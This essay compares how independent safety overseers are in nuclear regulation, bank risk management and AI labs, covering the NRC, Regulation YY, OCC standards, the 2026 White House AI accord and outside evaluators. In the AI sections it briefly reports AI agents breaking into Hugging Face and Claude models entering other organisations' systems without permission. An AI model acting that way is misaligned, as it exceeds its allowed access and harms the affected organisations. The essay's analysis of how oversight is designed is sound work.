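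Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. They spend 232 fewer hours a year on their own routine inspections and take over some work from regional specialists. The NRC originally relied on those specialists for knowledge that residents lacked. The commissioners ordered extra training to prepare residents for the new tasks.

King bases the case for the cuts on the industry's record since 2000. The yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60%. Sudden reactor shutdowns roughly halved, despite a slight recent rise. Findings above green were about 70% less common after 2015 than before. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that many of the inspections "don't yield a lot of safety benefit", according to Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency*, a CNN report from before the vote.

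The fall in shutdowns is good evidence that plants improved, because a lenient inspector cannot hide a shutdown. But they improved while the NRC was inspecting each site for about 2,000 hours a year, so their record cannot show how they would perform with 1,250 hours. Even an inspection that finds nothing may have given the plant a reason to prepare for it. King accepted that nobody could calculate exactly how many hours of inspection a plant needs.

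The commissioners also raised the threshold for recording a problem. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, plants must still correct everything inspectors find, but the agency expects to document fewer findings of very low significance. The published record will therefore look better even if the plants do not change. One formal staff objection concerned the new threshold, and the agency kept its text private.

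The plan also reduces the time inspectors spend checking for boric acid corrosion, the cause of the damage at Davis-Besse. King cited survey results and the industry's performance as reasons for the reduction, and left the rest of that inspection largely unchanged. Plant operators know far more about this kind of corrosion than they did in 2002.

Security inspections fell by more, about 50%, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The NRC currently tests a plant's guards with mock attacks. After the present three-year cycle, companies will run these exercises themselves and the NRC will watch.

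An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but feared that the agency would overlook problems and lose more staff. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not think cutting hours was wrong in itself, but said the agency had to check the results carefully.

The commissioners did order such checks. The staff must review the new engineering inspections after two years and later assess all the changes together. They can restore inspection hours if safety declines significantly. But the reactor lid at Davis-Besse corroded for years without causing an accident, so a decline may not show in the figures until the damage is severe.

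### Who controls the regulator

The President nominates the NRC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. The law sets the same grounds for removing them as it did for FTC commissioners. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without alleging any of those grounds. The day before, Hanson had voted for the ten-year limit on inspectors' stays, arguing in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) that compulsory moves made the posts hard to fill. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a court would be unlikely to enforce the commissioners' protection from removal.

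The White House budget office can also now review the NRC's safety rules before they take effect. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told CNN that Trump's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Allison Macfarlane, who once chaired the agency, compared the situation to Japan before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, when the regulator let a power company largely police itself. Her comparison is mainly a warning about what could happen, because Japan's regulator had grown close to the industry over many years and the NRC still has inspectors at every plant.

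The commissioners may have cut inspections for reasons other than fear of dismissal. Congress had asked for a more efficient system before Trump took office, and the staff had 25 years of data. Even Commissioner Marzano, a Biden nominee, approved the plan and praised the staff's work (*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, 2026). An elected government may also reasonably decide that a safe industry needs less inspection. But a commissioner who thinks the cuts have gone too far now has to consider that the President can probably dismiss any commissioner who says so.

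Further cuts may attract less attention. According to Morgan Lewis, the commissioners have decided that changes to the inspection system are no longer policy matters, so the staff can make them without a vote unless a majority of commissioners objects. The staff have also suggested that the next generation of reactors may not need resident inspectors. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) studied the agency's reforms and warned Congress and the administration not to let them damage public confidence in independent oversight.

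A resident inspector who finds a cracked pipe has nothing to fear from the plant's owner. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides how many hours the inspector has to look for more cracks, whether to report them and whether to fine the plant. If politicians or the industry can sway those decisions, they have little need to influence the inspector.

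## Chief risk officers in banks

A bank's chief risk officer limits the risks that business units can take, checks whether they keep to those limits, and warns the directors about new dangers. The officer works for the same bank as these units, which bring in its profits.

Of the four kinds of overseer, the chief risk officer has the least protection from the organization being overseen. If the risk officer refuses to let a head of trading exceed a limit, the head of trading can appeal to the chief executive, who may want the profit and often has a large say in the officer's bonus and career. A nuclear plant's owner has no such power over a resident inspector. An accounting firm that upsets a client may lose a fee, but unlike a risk officer, it doesn't depend on a single employer.

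The officer's position also has advantages. A risk officer can learn of a dangerous trade before the bank makes it, while auditors and inspectors general mostly examine past events. The officer knows the business from the inside and may have the authority to refuse a request for a higher risk limit.

Any protection for a chief risk officer has to come from the bank's directors and from its supervisors, the government officials who examine banks. Directors can hear the officer's warnings first-hand and refuse to let the chief executive dismiss the officer. Supervisors can criticise a bank whose directors do neither. But supervisors do not choose the officer, and directors may do little more than approve the chief executive's choice.

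### The Federal Reserve's rule

Legislators blamed bank directors for the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis, as Wishnick recounts in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (Arizona Law Review, 2026). In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies, to require the largest of them to have risk committees on their boards. The Federal Reserve did so in 2014 as part of Regulation YY.

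The strictest version of the rule applies to holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. Each company's risk committee must deal only with risk and report directly to the full board. It must meet, and hear from the chief risk officer, at least once a quarter. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

Regulation YY requires the risk committee's chair to be independent. The chair cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years or be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time, and must also meet the stock exchange's or the SEC's definition of an independent director. The regulation sets no such tests for the other members, whereas every member of an audit committee must be independent. A director who earns consulting fees from a bank could apparently sit on its risk committee but not on its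 audit committee.

The chief risk officer must report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, so the chief executive cannot easily keep a warning from the directors. An officer who reported only to the committee, which might meet four times a year, could lose touch with the bank's daily decisions. The rule does not specify whose instructions the officer should follow when the chief executive and the committee disagree.

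The rule also makes the officer responsible for both fixing and reporting weaknesses in risk management. An officer who tells the committee that an old weakness persists is therefore partly reporting their own failure. INTOSAI keeps state auditors out of management to avoid this kind of conflict.

Regulation YY covers appointment in much less detail. The company must appoint an experienced chief risk officer, but the rule does not specify who chooses the officer. It does not require the directors to approve a dismissal, or even to hear the reasons for it, and it sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. A bonus based on trading profits would probably break that requirement, but it would be hard to prove that a chief executive had withheld a raise because of an unwelcome report.

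### The OCC's standards

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises banks with a national charter. In 2010 it began telling large banks informally that it expected better risk management, and in 2014 it turned these expectations into written standards. The standards apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets and to smaller banks in the same corporate group.

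Under the OCC standards, the board or its risk committee must approve the chief risk officer's appointment, removal and annual pay. The officer ranks one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board. No executive from a "front line" unit, meaning one that earns revenue, cuts costs, or provides operational support or technology, may supervise the risk staff.

| Subject | Regulation YY | OCC standards |
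|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company must appoint an officer, but the rule leaves open who decides | The board or risk committee approves |
| Removal | No requirement | The board or risk committee approves |
| Pay | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | The board or risk committee approves |
| Reporting line | To the chief executive and the risk committee | One level below the chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board |
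| Disagreement with the chief executive | No specific requirement | The risk staff must tell the board or risk committee |

The requirement to report disagreements may help the officer as much as the rule on dismissal does. Taking a disagreement with the chief executive to the directors would normally look disloyal, but the standards require it. When the risk staff's view of a risk differs significantly from a business unit's, they must tell both the chief executive and the directors. When it differs from the chief executive's, they must tell the directors.

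A bank's internal auditors check whether the risk staff follow the bank's framework for managing risk, and report significant failures to the audit committee. That committee must approve the appointment and removal of the chief internal auditor. Bankers call the business units, the risk staff and the internal auditors the "three lines of defense".

The power to approve an appointment is still only a veto, so a chief executive can propose a lenient candidate and never mention a stricter one, much as finance chiefs often steer the choice of auditor. A chief executive who cannot dismiss a risk officer outright can exclude the officer from important meetings until the officer resigns. Under the standards, a bank's board needs only two independent directors, although other rules may require more at its parent company. If the full board decides on a dismissal, most of the directors voting could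 therefore be close to the chief executive.

The standards are also easier to waive than a regulation. When a bank breaks one of the OCC's safety regulations, the law requires the agency to demand a compliance plan. The OCC issued these standards as guidelines, so it can choose whether to demand one (OCC, 2014). If it does, the bank has 30 days to submit the plan. If the plan or the bank's conduct falls short, the OCC can issue a public order and enforce it in court or with fines. A risk officer whom the bank dismissed without the board's approval has no part in this procedure and depends on the OCC to act.

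### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse both collapsed in the banking panic of 2023, and both had risk committees that Regulation YY required. Wishnick reports that Silicon Valley Bank's committee tolerated breaches of important internal risk controls and approved transactions that left the bank more exposed to rising interest rates. When rates rise, fixed-rate bonds lose value, so a bank that holds many of them can suffer large losses. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

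The Swiss bank Credit Suisse had a separate risk committee for its US business. The bank lost $5.5 billion under that committee's oversight by lending to Archegos Capital Management, a firm that invested one rich person's money. Credit Suisse survived the loss but later had to sell itself to its rival UBS. To make the sale possible, the Swiss central bank lent $100 billion and the government agreed to bear up to $9 billion of losses.

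A direct line from the risk officer to the committee gets warnings to the directors, but they can still ignore them. Such a line would not have been enough to save Silicon Valley Bank, because its committee tolerated the breaches.

Wishnick argues that risk committees are too lenient because directors serve shareholders, who want a bank to take more risk than is good for the public. For example, a bank might have $100 billion in assets, of which $8 billion is shareholders' money and the rest comes from depositors. Suppose it can make a bet with a 90% chance of gaining $4 billion and a 10% chance of losing $40 billion. The bet loses $0.4 billion on average, but shareholders gain an average of $2.8 billion because they can lose no more than their $8 billion. Depositors or the public would have to cover the other $32 billion of a loss.

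A risk officer who faithfully serves such shareholders, and reports to a board fully independent of the chief executive, might still approve this bet. Independence from managers would protect shareholders but not necessarily depositors or taxpayers.

The Federal Reserve could have written its rules to deal with this conflict, but Wishnick finds that it mostly did not. It gave risk committees no explicit duty to protect the public from a bank's failure and did not tie members' pay to doing so. It also did not hold members accountable for knowingly or recklessly letting a bank exceed its risk limits. Wishnick suggests that the Federal Reserve could change committees' charters and members' pay, and take action against individual directors. However, the threat of penalties could make good directors harder to recruit and people less willing to share information with the committee.

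Loyalty to shareholders may not explain what happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Shareholders usually lose almost everything when a bank fails, so even a committee that cared only about them had good reason to worry about rising interest rates. Its members may have misjudged the danger. In that case, the bank needed directors with more expertise or a more persuasive risk officer, and changing members' pay would have done little.

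Congress could also rely less on directors and more on direct limits on risk. If the shareholders in the example had $40 billion of their own money in the bank, they would bear the whole loss and have no reason to want the bet. Wishnick cites the legal scholar Urska Velikonja, who argues that, for political reasons, board reforms often take the place of such limits.

### Do strong risk officers make banks safer?

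Two collapses show that a risk committee can fail, but not how often committees succeed, because when a risk officer talks a bank out of a bad loan, there is no loss to investigate. A fair test would have to include banks that stayed out of trouble.

Comparisons across banks can also mislead. Directors who fear losses are more likely to appoint a strong risk officer, and also more likely to keep lending cautious whoever holds the post. Their banks would lose less money in a crisis, and a researcher could wrongly credit the officer. This is called reverse causation, because the bank's caution leads it to appoint a strong officer.

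The bias can also run the other way. A bank that takes large risks needs a strong officer more, and a bank that has just suffered a loss may appoint one to reassure its supervisors. If such banks then do worse than others, strong officers will look useless even if they prevented much bigger losses.

Following the same bank over time controls for lasting differences between banks, such as a tradition of caution. But a bank that promotes its risk officer after a scare will probably also sell its riskiest assets. A better study would examine a change that regulators impose on many banks at once, because the banks would not have chosen its timing.

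The OCC may soon provide such a change by exempting most banks from its standards. Researchers could then see whether exempt banks took more risk than those still covered. The comparison would be imperfect, because only the very largest banks would still be covered. Comparing exempt banks that kept the board's veto with those that dropped it would have the original problem again, since the more cautious banks would probably keep it.

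### What regulators have changed since late 2025

In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of banks they cover from 38 to eight (Federal Register, 2025). The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex or unusually risky operations, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. It also asked whether to abolish the standards.

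The OCC described the standards as extremely prescriptive and argued that their burden may be justified only at the largest banks. It expects other banks to maintain strong risk management of their own design, which would leave their boards more time for strategy and for supervising executives. This argument is fair for some of the standards, such as the detailed instructions on what internal auditors' reports must contain. It is weaker for the requirement that the board approve a risk officer's dismissal, which takes little of a board's time in most years.

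The 30 exempt banks would no longer be subject to the standards' rule on appointing and removing chief risk officers, though they could keep the directors' veto over dismissals. Those whose parent companies have at least $100 billion in assets would still come under the Regulation YY requirement that the chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and the risk committee.

The comment period for the proposal closed in March 2026. By early September, the proposal was not on the OCC's list of final rules (OCC, 2026). In April, however, the OCC had rescinded separate guidelines on how large banks should plan for recovery from a crisis.

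Supervisors have also made it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told Federal Reserve examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on processes and paperwork. Examiners can now issue a formal criticism on safety grounds only if they conclude that a problem has significantly harmed the bank's finances, or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank left it alone. To take enforcement action over an unsafe practice, they must find an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, where "abnormal" means substantially higher than significant.

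This may make it harder for supervisors to protect a risk officer. A large holding company with no chief risk officer would be breaking Regulation YY, and examiners are still supposed to identify such violations. But if a company appoints an officer and then excludes that person from decisions, an examiner would have to show that the exclusion was likely to do significant financial harm, which is difficult before the bank has lost any money. Otherwise, the examiner could offer only an observation, which the bank is free to ignore.

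Examiners will also find it harder to spot a weak risk officer by comparing banks. Guynn and Williams told the teams that supervise large banks to stop reviewing the same practice at several banks at once, unless a senior official decides the benefits outweigh the costs. They also told examiners to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, unless those auditors are ineffective or have not checked. And they encouraged banks to report supervisors who depart from the new principles. Such reports could restrain an examiner who makes unreasonable demands, but they also give banks a way to pressure a strict one.

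If a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will now normally treat the matter as an observation instead of a formal criticism. This could help risk officers, who can tell the chief executive that admitting a problem early will probably spare the bank a worse result.

Other supervisors have moved in the same direction. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a joint rule that took effect on 2 November. Under the rule, a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from accepted standards of prudence and either has done or is likely to do material harm to the bank's finances, or threatens the deposit insurance fund with a material loss, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*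 (2026) describes this as the first binding definition of the term. In May, US regulators also proposed basing banks' safety ratings more on material financial risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026).

Supporters of these changes can also point to Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Register quotes Jeremy Newell, who told Congress in 2023 that supervisors had become overwhelmingly focused on banks' processes and had neglected the underlying financial risks. Examiners with less paperwork to review might have pressed the bank harder about one such risk, its exposure to interest rates. But the bank's committee also tolerated breaches of internal controls, a failure of process, and examiners who look less closely at processes may miss that kind of warning.

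The Federal Reserve may also reduce the number of companies under its own rules. Its head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, said in June 2026 that it was updating its thresholds "to reflect economic growth and inflation" (Roland, 2026, *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says*). In October it planned to let banks grow bigger before tougher standards apply (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). By December it was working on a proposal to adjust the fixed dollar thresholds in its regulations every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

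Bowman argues that a fixed threshold covers more banks as prices rise, even if they are no riskier than before. The rule on chief risk officers has a fixed threshold of $100 billion, though none of these announcements mentions that rule. The OCC cites Regulation YY as one of the rules that already encourage good governance at banks it would exempt from its own standards. If the Federal Reserve raises the $100 billion threshold too, some of those banks could lose both the directors' veto over dismissals and the risk officer's guaranteed line to the board.

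## Who appoints safety staff and board committees inside AI labs

Safety staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, assess the models' dangers and can advise against or block their use. Like a bank's chief risk officer, they can find a problem before a product reaches customers, but they work for the executives whose plans they may have to oppose.

Safety staff at the leading private labs usually receive part of their pay in company shares. A researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if delaying a model cut the company's value by 5%. A US federal rule covers the pay of bank risk officers, but none covers the pay of safety staff at AI labs.

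### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors of the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure on conditions that include making the Safety and Security Committee part of the Foundation's board. The committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

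The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the chair when the restructuring took effect. The terms also require the company's directors to put the mission before shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions.

Few overseers in banking or accounting have as much formal power as this committee. But when OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who was not also on the company's board. So most of the people who could replace the committee's members were directors of the company, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. The restructuring terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

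OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads its work on catastrophic dangers, is an employee. The company advertised the post in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus shares. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a group of staff reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. So the head of preparedness can advise against a release but cannot stop it alone.

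OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). This shows that the company is sometimes willing to delay a model, but it doesn't show that its safety staff could have forced the delay.

OpenAI executives ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times reported this from company emails, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The executives wanted faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. The staff had raised the problem but lacked the power to make anyone act on it.

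Directors can lose a dispute with a chief executive even when they have full legal authority to dismiss him. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and the company could not run without its staff and investors. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

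### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gave a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, the power to elect some of its directors. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, that number would grow to a majority of the board. The trustees also choose their own successors, so neither the chief executive nor an investor can pick a friendlier one.

A large enough majority of shareholders can change the rules of Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent, and in 2023 Anthropic did not publish how large that majority had to be. The trustees choose directors but not safety staff, and they cannot block a model's release themselves. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the model could be out before they succeeded.

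Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's compliance with its own policy on testing models and guarding against their dangers. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post that month. A chief executive would find it harder to push aside a co-founder than an ordinary employee. But Kaplan also helped lead the research he was checking and had a large financial stake in its success. Anthropic can also change the officer's powers by rewriting the policy, which it has revised several times.

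Google DeepMind's overseers are less separate from the company. DeepMind is part of Google and has no outside shareholders or trustees of its own. It spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. DeepMind executives chair the internal council that reviews models for safety. Google pays the council's members and has published little about how it chooses them or who could remove them.

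Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shareholder votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, as does Elon Musk at SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. A director with no business ties to such a company can still owe their seat to its founder. If a safety committee at Meta refused to approve a model, Zuckerberg could replace its members at the next election of directors.

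### Hiring people who share the mission

AI labs recruit many of their safety researchers from people who already worry about advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. A researcher who took the job to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to object that does not depend on pay, and will probably find it easier to resign on principle.

But the same belief can make a researcher more compliant. Many people at these labs think the world is safer if careful developers stay ahead of careless ones. To them, delaying a model is a safety risk as well as a financial loss, because a less careful rival might take the lead. Someone who accepts this argument can sincerely approve one doubtful release after another. This resembles what James Kwak calls cultural capture, except that the lab may not need to change an overseer's outlook if it hires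 people who already share its own.

Two departures from OpenAI in 2024 show that at least some safety researchers stood firm against their employer. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, left that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing put at risk shares he valued at about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the threat to take back former employees' shares.

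A resignation can warn the public, but it also removes a strict overseer, and the executives then choose the successor. If strict researchers leave more often than lenient ones, the safety staff becomes more lenient even if the executives dismiss no one.

The staff revolt of 2023 is harder to interpret. OpenAI's employees had joined a company whose stated mission was to benefit humanity, and nearly all of them sided with its chief executive against the board that was meant to protect that mission. They may have thought the board was wrong, since it had explained little about why it fired him. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

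These cases cannot show whether sharing a lab's mission makes staff firmer overall, because resignations and protests attract attention while a researcher's decision not to raise a concern goes unrecorded. A better test would compare the judgements of safety staff with those of outsiders who had seen the same evidence about the same models.

### An internal auditor for AI labs

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a more conventional structure before most of these disputes. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*, first released in 2022, he adapted the model that banks use. Research and product teams would be the first line and manage the risks of what they build. Risk specialists would be the second line and advise and challenge those teams, and internal auditors would check the work of both.

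Schuett argued for internal auditors in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, released the following year. The auditors would be independent of senior managers and report directly to the board. Since dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, directors who hear only from managers may not know how large the risks are or whether the company's precautions work. The auditors could tell them, and employees could raise concerns with the auditors in confidence.

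Schuett also warns that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem may be the hardest to fix at an AI lab, because the people who best understand a new model are usually the ones who built it.

Labs have since accepted parts of this structure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to assign responsibility for managing risks, monitoring them, checking that the risk management works, and overseeing all of it from the board. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. An agreement between six companies and the US President in September 2026 included a similar division of work.

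### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Five of the executives came from AI developers: Greg Brockman from OpenAI, Dario Amodei from Anthropic, Elon Musk from xAI, Sundar Pichai from Google and Mark Zuckerberg from Meta. The sixth was Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips that AI labs use.

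Zuckerberg suggested the accord and circulated a draft before the meeting, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, as first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The heads of the overseen companies therefore wrote much of the plan for their own oversight. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it.

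The accord calls for four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
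- An internal team: its job is to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside check: the company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses whether the controls work.
- A board committee: independent directors oversee the staff who run the controls and both the internal and external auditors, receive their reports, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

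This looks much like Schuett's structure with an external auditor added, but the accord requires the internal team both to check the controls and to get problems fixed. Schuett would separate those jobs, which also conflict for chief risk officers at large banks.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that some signatories already did parts of this or had promised to. The language on break-ins also followed real incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

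### Who chooses the auditor

Under the accord, each company chooses its own external auditor. No outside body has a say, and the accord does not specify who within the company decides. The board committee is to oversee the auditor and receive its reports, and a determined committee could argue that this includes hiring and dismissing it. But the accord does not give the committee those powers, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives to audit committees. A chief executive could therefore pick the auditor and agree the fee before the committee is involved.

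Zuckerberg told reporters to expect internal risk reviews and external auditors, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Banking and company accounting use the same terms, but the accord includes few of the rules that support them in those fields.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, compares AI assessment with financial audit, where auditors spent decades developing standards for competence and independence. The accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a strict firm with full access to its models, while the other hires the firm that designed its controls and lets it examine only a few of them.

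That second arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's at Enron. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before starting work, use defined criteria and accept independent reviews of their quality. A developer may dispute a finding or try to narrow the scope after the work has begun, so the assessor must be free to report the original risk. Desai would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the gaps she points out are real.

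Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wrote that airlines do not certify their own planes and grade each other, and that nuclear operators and drug manufacturers may not do so either (Khanna, 2026). This somewhat overstates the independence of aviation certification, because Boeing's own employees do much of the work. Still, the Federal Aviation Administration can veto Boeing's candidates for this work, and the accord gives nobody outside an AI lab a similar veto over the lab's auditor.

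### Deadlines without penalties

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December 2026 the White House published dates agreed with the six companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The dates came out of a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
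|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and schedule for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. The board committee does not have to have met by then either, and the January date for its meeting is only a target. At a company without such a committee, managers will probably choose the auditor because nobody else is in place to do it.

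The accord has no penalties. Johnson called it a statement of principles that "sets forth expectations", while Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other because a disaster would put them at risk. A similar risk did not make Andersen a strict auditor. Rival labs would also struggle to police each other because they cannot inspect each other's unreleased models. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but all of them would benefit from lenient ones.

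Trump also argued that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are complex. Outsiders do know less than the people who train a model, and a regulator without expertise might approve whatever a lab told it. But an outside auditor, as in the accord's own third layer, faces the same difficulty, so the argument is also a reason not to rely on that layer unless the auditor has good access and enough skill.

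A voluntary accord had the advantage of speed. Johnson described agreement in Congress as "elusive", and the signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn their commitments into law. Rugaber and colleagues report that Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers.

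Courts may supply some of the missing pressure, since a lab that expects to be sued has a reason to want a thorough audit. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. But a lab that expects lawsuits may also want the audit's findings kept vague, because a written warning that managers ignored could help the people suing it.

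The administration can also apply pressure informally. In October the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the commitments remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31.

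## Who would choose the outside evaluators of AI labs

An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from an AI developer, that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. No federal law requires a developer to admit one. A developer that wants an outside opinion invites an evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. The developer decides when the work starts, how long it lasts and what the evaluator may see.

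In 2025 METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. But because METR had seen sensitive information, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this and noted that its other published reports had not needed such approval, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI changed anything.

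METR also reported on the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks its report shows that the agents strategized and planned long-term to a worrying degree. He complains that evaluators invited by developers to investigate an incident get "all of six days" and then have to explain publicly what they were not allowed to do. The company whose system caused the harm sets the limits of the inquiry, and it does not have to invite a strict evaluator again.

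In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told the Senate in September 2026 that audits of AI models must be both mandatory and independent. The coalition wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Congress could make audits mandatory but not independent by requiring every lab to have an evaluator and letting the lab pick it.

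### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September but none had reached the floor.

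The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of overseer. The first is an auditor, who would check once a year whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. These audits would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The developer would hire the auditor and could pay it, but could not make the payment depend on the findings. Neither could have a financial interest in the other.

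The second is an "independent verification organisation", or verifier. Only the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need one. The verifier judges whether a developer's precautions are good enough, as well as whether the developer keeps its promises.

To pass, a model must have expected benefits greater than its expected loss from a catastrophe. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell these two cases apart, so a lenient verifier could pass the model without misreporting any test results.

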